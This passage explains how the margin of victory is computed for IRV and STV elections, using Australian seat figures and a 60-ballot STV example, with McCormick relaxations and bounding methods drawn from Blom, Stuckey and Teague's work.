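Electing a particular alternative government is a constructive attack, so it matters who replaces the winner. The algorithm therefore starts its search only from candidates of the chosen parties. In the seat of Sydney, changing 2,864 ballots would have been enough to elect an independent, but electing Labor would have taken 5,583 changes. Labor needed 13 more seats for a majority, which would have required changing 22,746 ballots in total. A coalition of Labor and the Greens needed 10 more seats, which would have required changing 16,349.

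### Why STV is harder

STV elects a candidate who reaches a *quota* of votes. With 60 ballots and two seats, the quota is 60/3 + 1 = 21. Votes above the quota, called the surplus, pass to other candidates. *Towards Computing the Margin of Victory in STV Elections* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague, 2017) studies the version in which every ballot that can move on does so at the same reduced value. If nobody has a quota, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, as in IRV.

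One example has 60 ballots, with candidates listed in order of preference: 20 for a alone, 6 for ac, 4 for bc, 6 for bcd, 9 for cd and 15 for dab. Candidate a wins the first seat with 26 votes, a surplus of 5 over the quota of 21. Twenty of a's ballots list no other candidate, so the surplus passes to c through the other 6, each worth 5/6 of a vote, and c rises from 9 votes to 14. Candidate b is then eliminated with 10 votes, which all pass to c, and c wins the second seat with 24.

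Suppose an attacker changes one of the ballots that list only a to ad. Seven ballots now share the surplus of 5, so each is worth 5/7 of a vote and c receives 4.29 votes instead of 5. After a second such change, each ballot is worth 5/8 and c receives 3.75. So c loses 0.71 votes from the first change and 0.54 from the second. In a linear program, every changed ballot of the same kind must have the same effect, so no linear constraint describes this transfer.

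Let A be the number of votes for the elected candidate, Q the quota, T the number of ballots that can move on, and y the number of those that go to c. If τ is the value of each transferred ballot and g is what c gains, then

$$\tau \, T = A - Q, \qquad g = \tau \, y.$$

All of these except Q depend on which ballots the attacker changes, so both equations multiply one variable by another. (If T is smaller than the surplus, τ is 1.) Transferred ballots skip candidates who already have a quota, so the program also needs on/off variables to mark those candidates. These variables multiply the transfers as well. The result is a *mixed-integer non-linear program*, in which some variables must be whole numbers and some constraints are not linear.

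Under IRV, the list of candidates still standing determines where each ballot counts, so the search can run backwards. Under STV, a ballot's value also depends on earlier surpluses, so Blom and colleagues must build orders forwards from the first round, deciding at each step who is elected or eliminated. With n candidates and k seats, they count up to n! orders for each possible set of k winners.

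The example starts from a plan that changes two ballots. It moves two cd ballots to b, which ties b and c on 12. If c loses the tie, c's remaining cd ballots pass to d, who reaches 22 and takes the seat. The search then looks for a plan that changes fewer ballots. Of the eight possible first steps, only electing a has a bound below 2, and no continuation of that step changes fewer than two ballots. The margin is therefore 2.

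### Bounds in place of exact margins

Blom and colleagues solved these programs with SCIP, a solver that accepts non-linear constraints. SCIP was sometimes slow even on small elections, so they stopped it when it went too long without finding a better solution. A search stopped this way can give lower and upper bounds instead of the exact margin. Their small test elections had 4 to 13 candidates, and they concluded that the exact method would not scale to real elections with dozens of candidates.

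For larger elections, they replace each product with linear inequalities that allow the true value and some others besides. This relaxation gives a lower bound on the margin. The simplest choice is the *McCormick inequalities*. Suppose a product z = τy has τ between 0 and 1 and y between 0 and 100. The inequalities are:

$$z \ge 0, \quad z \ge 100\tau + y - 100, \quad z \le 100\tau, \quad z \le y.$$

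At τ = 0.4 and y = 50, the true product is 20, but the inequalities allow any value from 0 to 40. In the relaxed program, a transfer could therefore deliver anywhere from no votes to twice the correct number, depending on what helps the attacker most.

Splitting the range of τ into pieces, each with its own inequalities, tightens the bounds. An on/off variable selects the piece that contains τ. With two pieces, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, the allowed range at the same point shrinks to between 15 and 25. More pieces tighten the bounds further, but each one adds an on/off variable for every surplus, which gives the solver more cases to search.

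Any set of ballot changes that alters who wins gives an upper bound on the margin. One method, adapted from IRV, takes each round in which a candidate is eliminated and finds the fewest ballot changes that would eliminate an eventual winner instead. Another gives a losing candidate enough first preferences to reach the quota. Neither is guaranteed to find the smallest set of changes, so the true margin may be well below the lower of the two bounds.

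The attacker's best known plan can also narrow the range of τ before the solver starts. In the 60-ballot example, any better plan would change only one ballot. One change alters a's surplus, which is 5, and the number of transferable ballots, which is 6, by at most 1 each. Across the possible combinations, τ stays between 2/3 and 1, so the relaxation no longer has to allow for values near 0. The range widens as the best known plan changes more ballots. Five changes are enough to remove a's surplus entirely, and τ can then be anything from 0 to 1.
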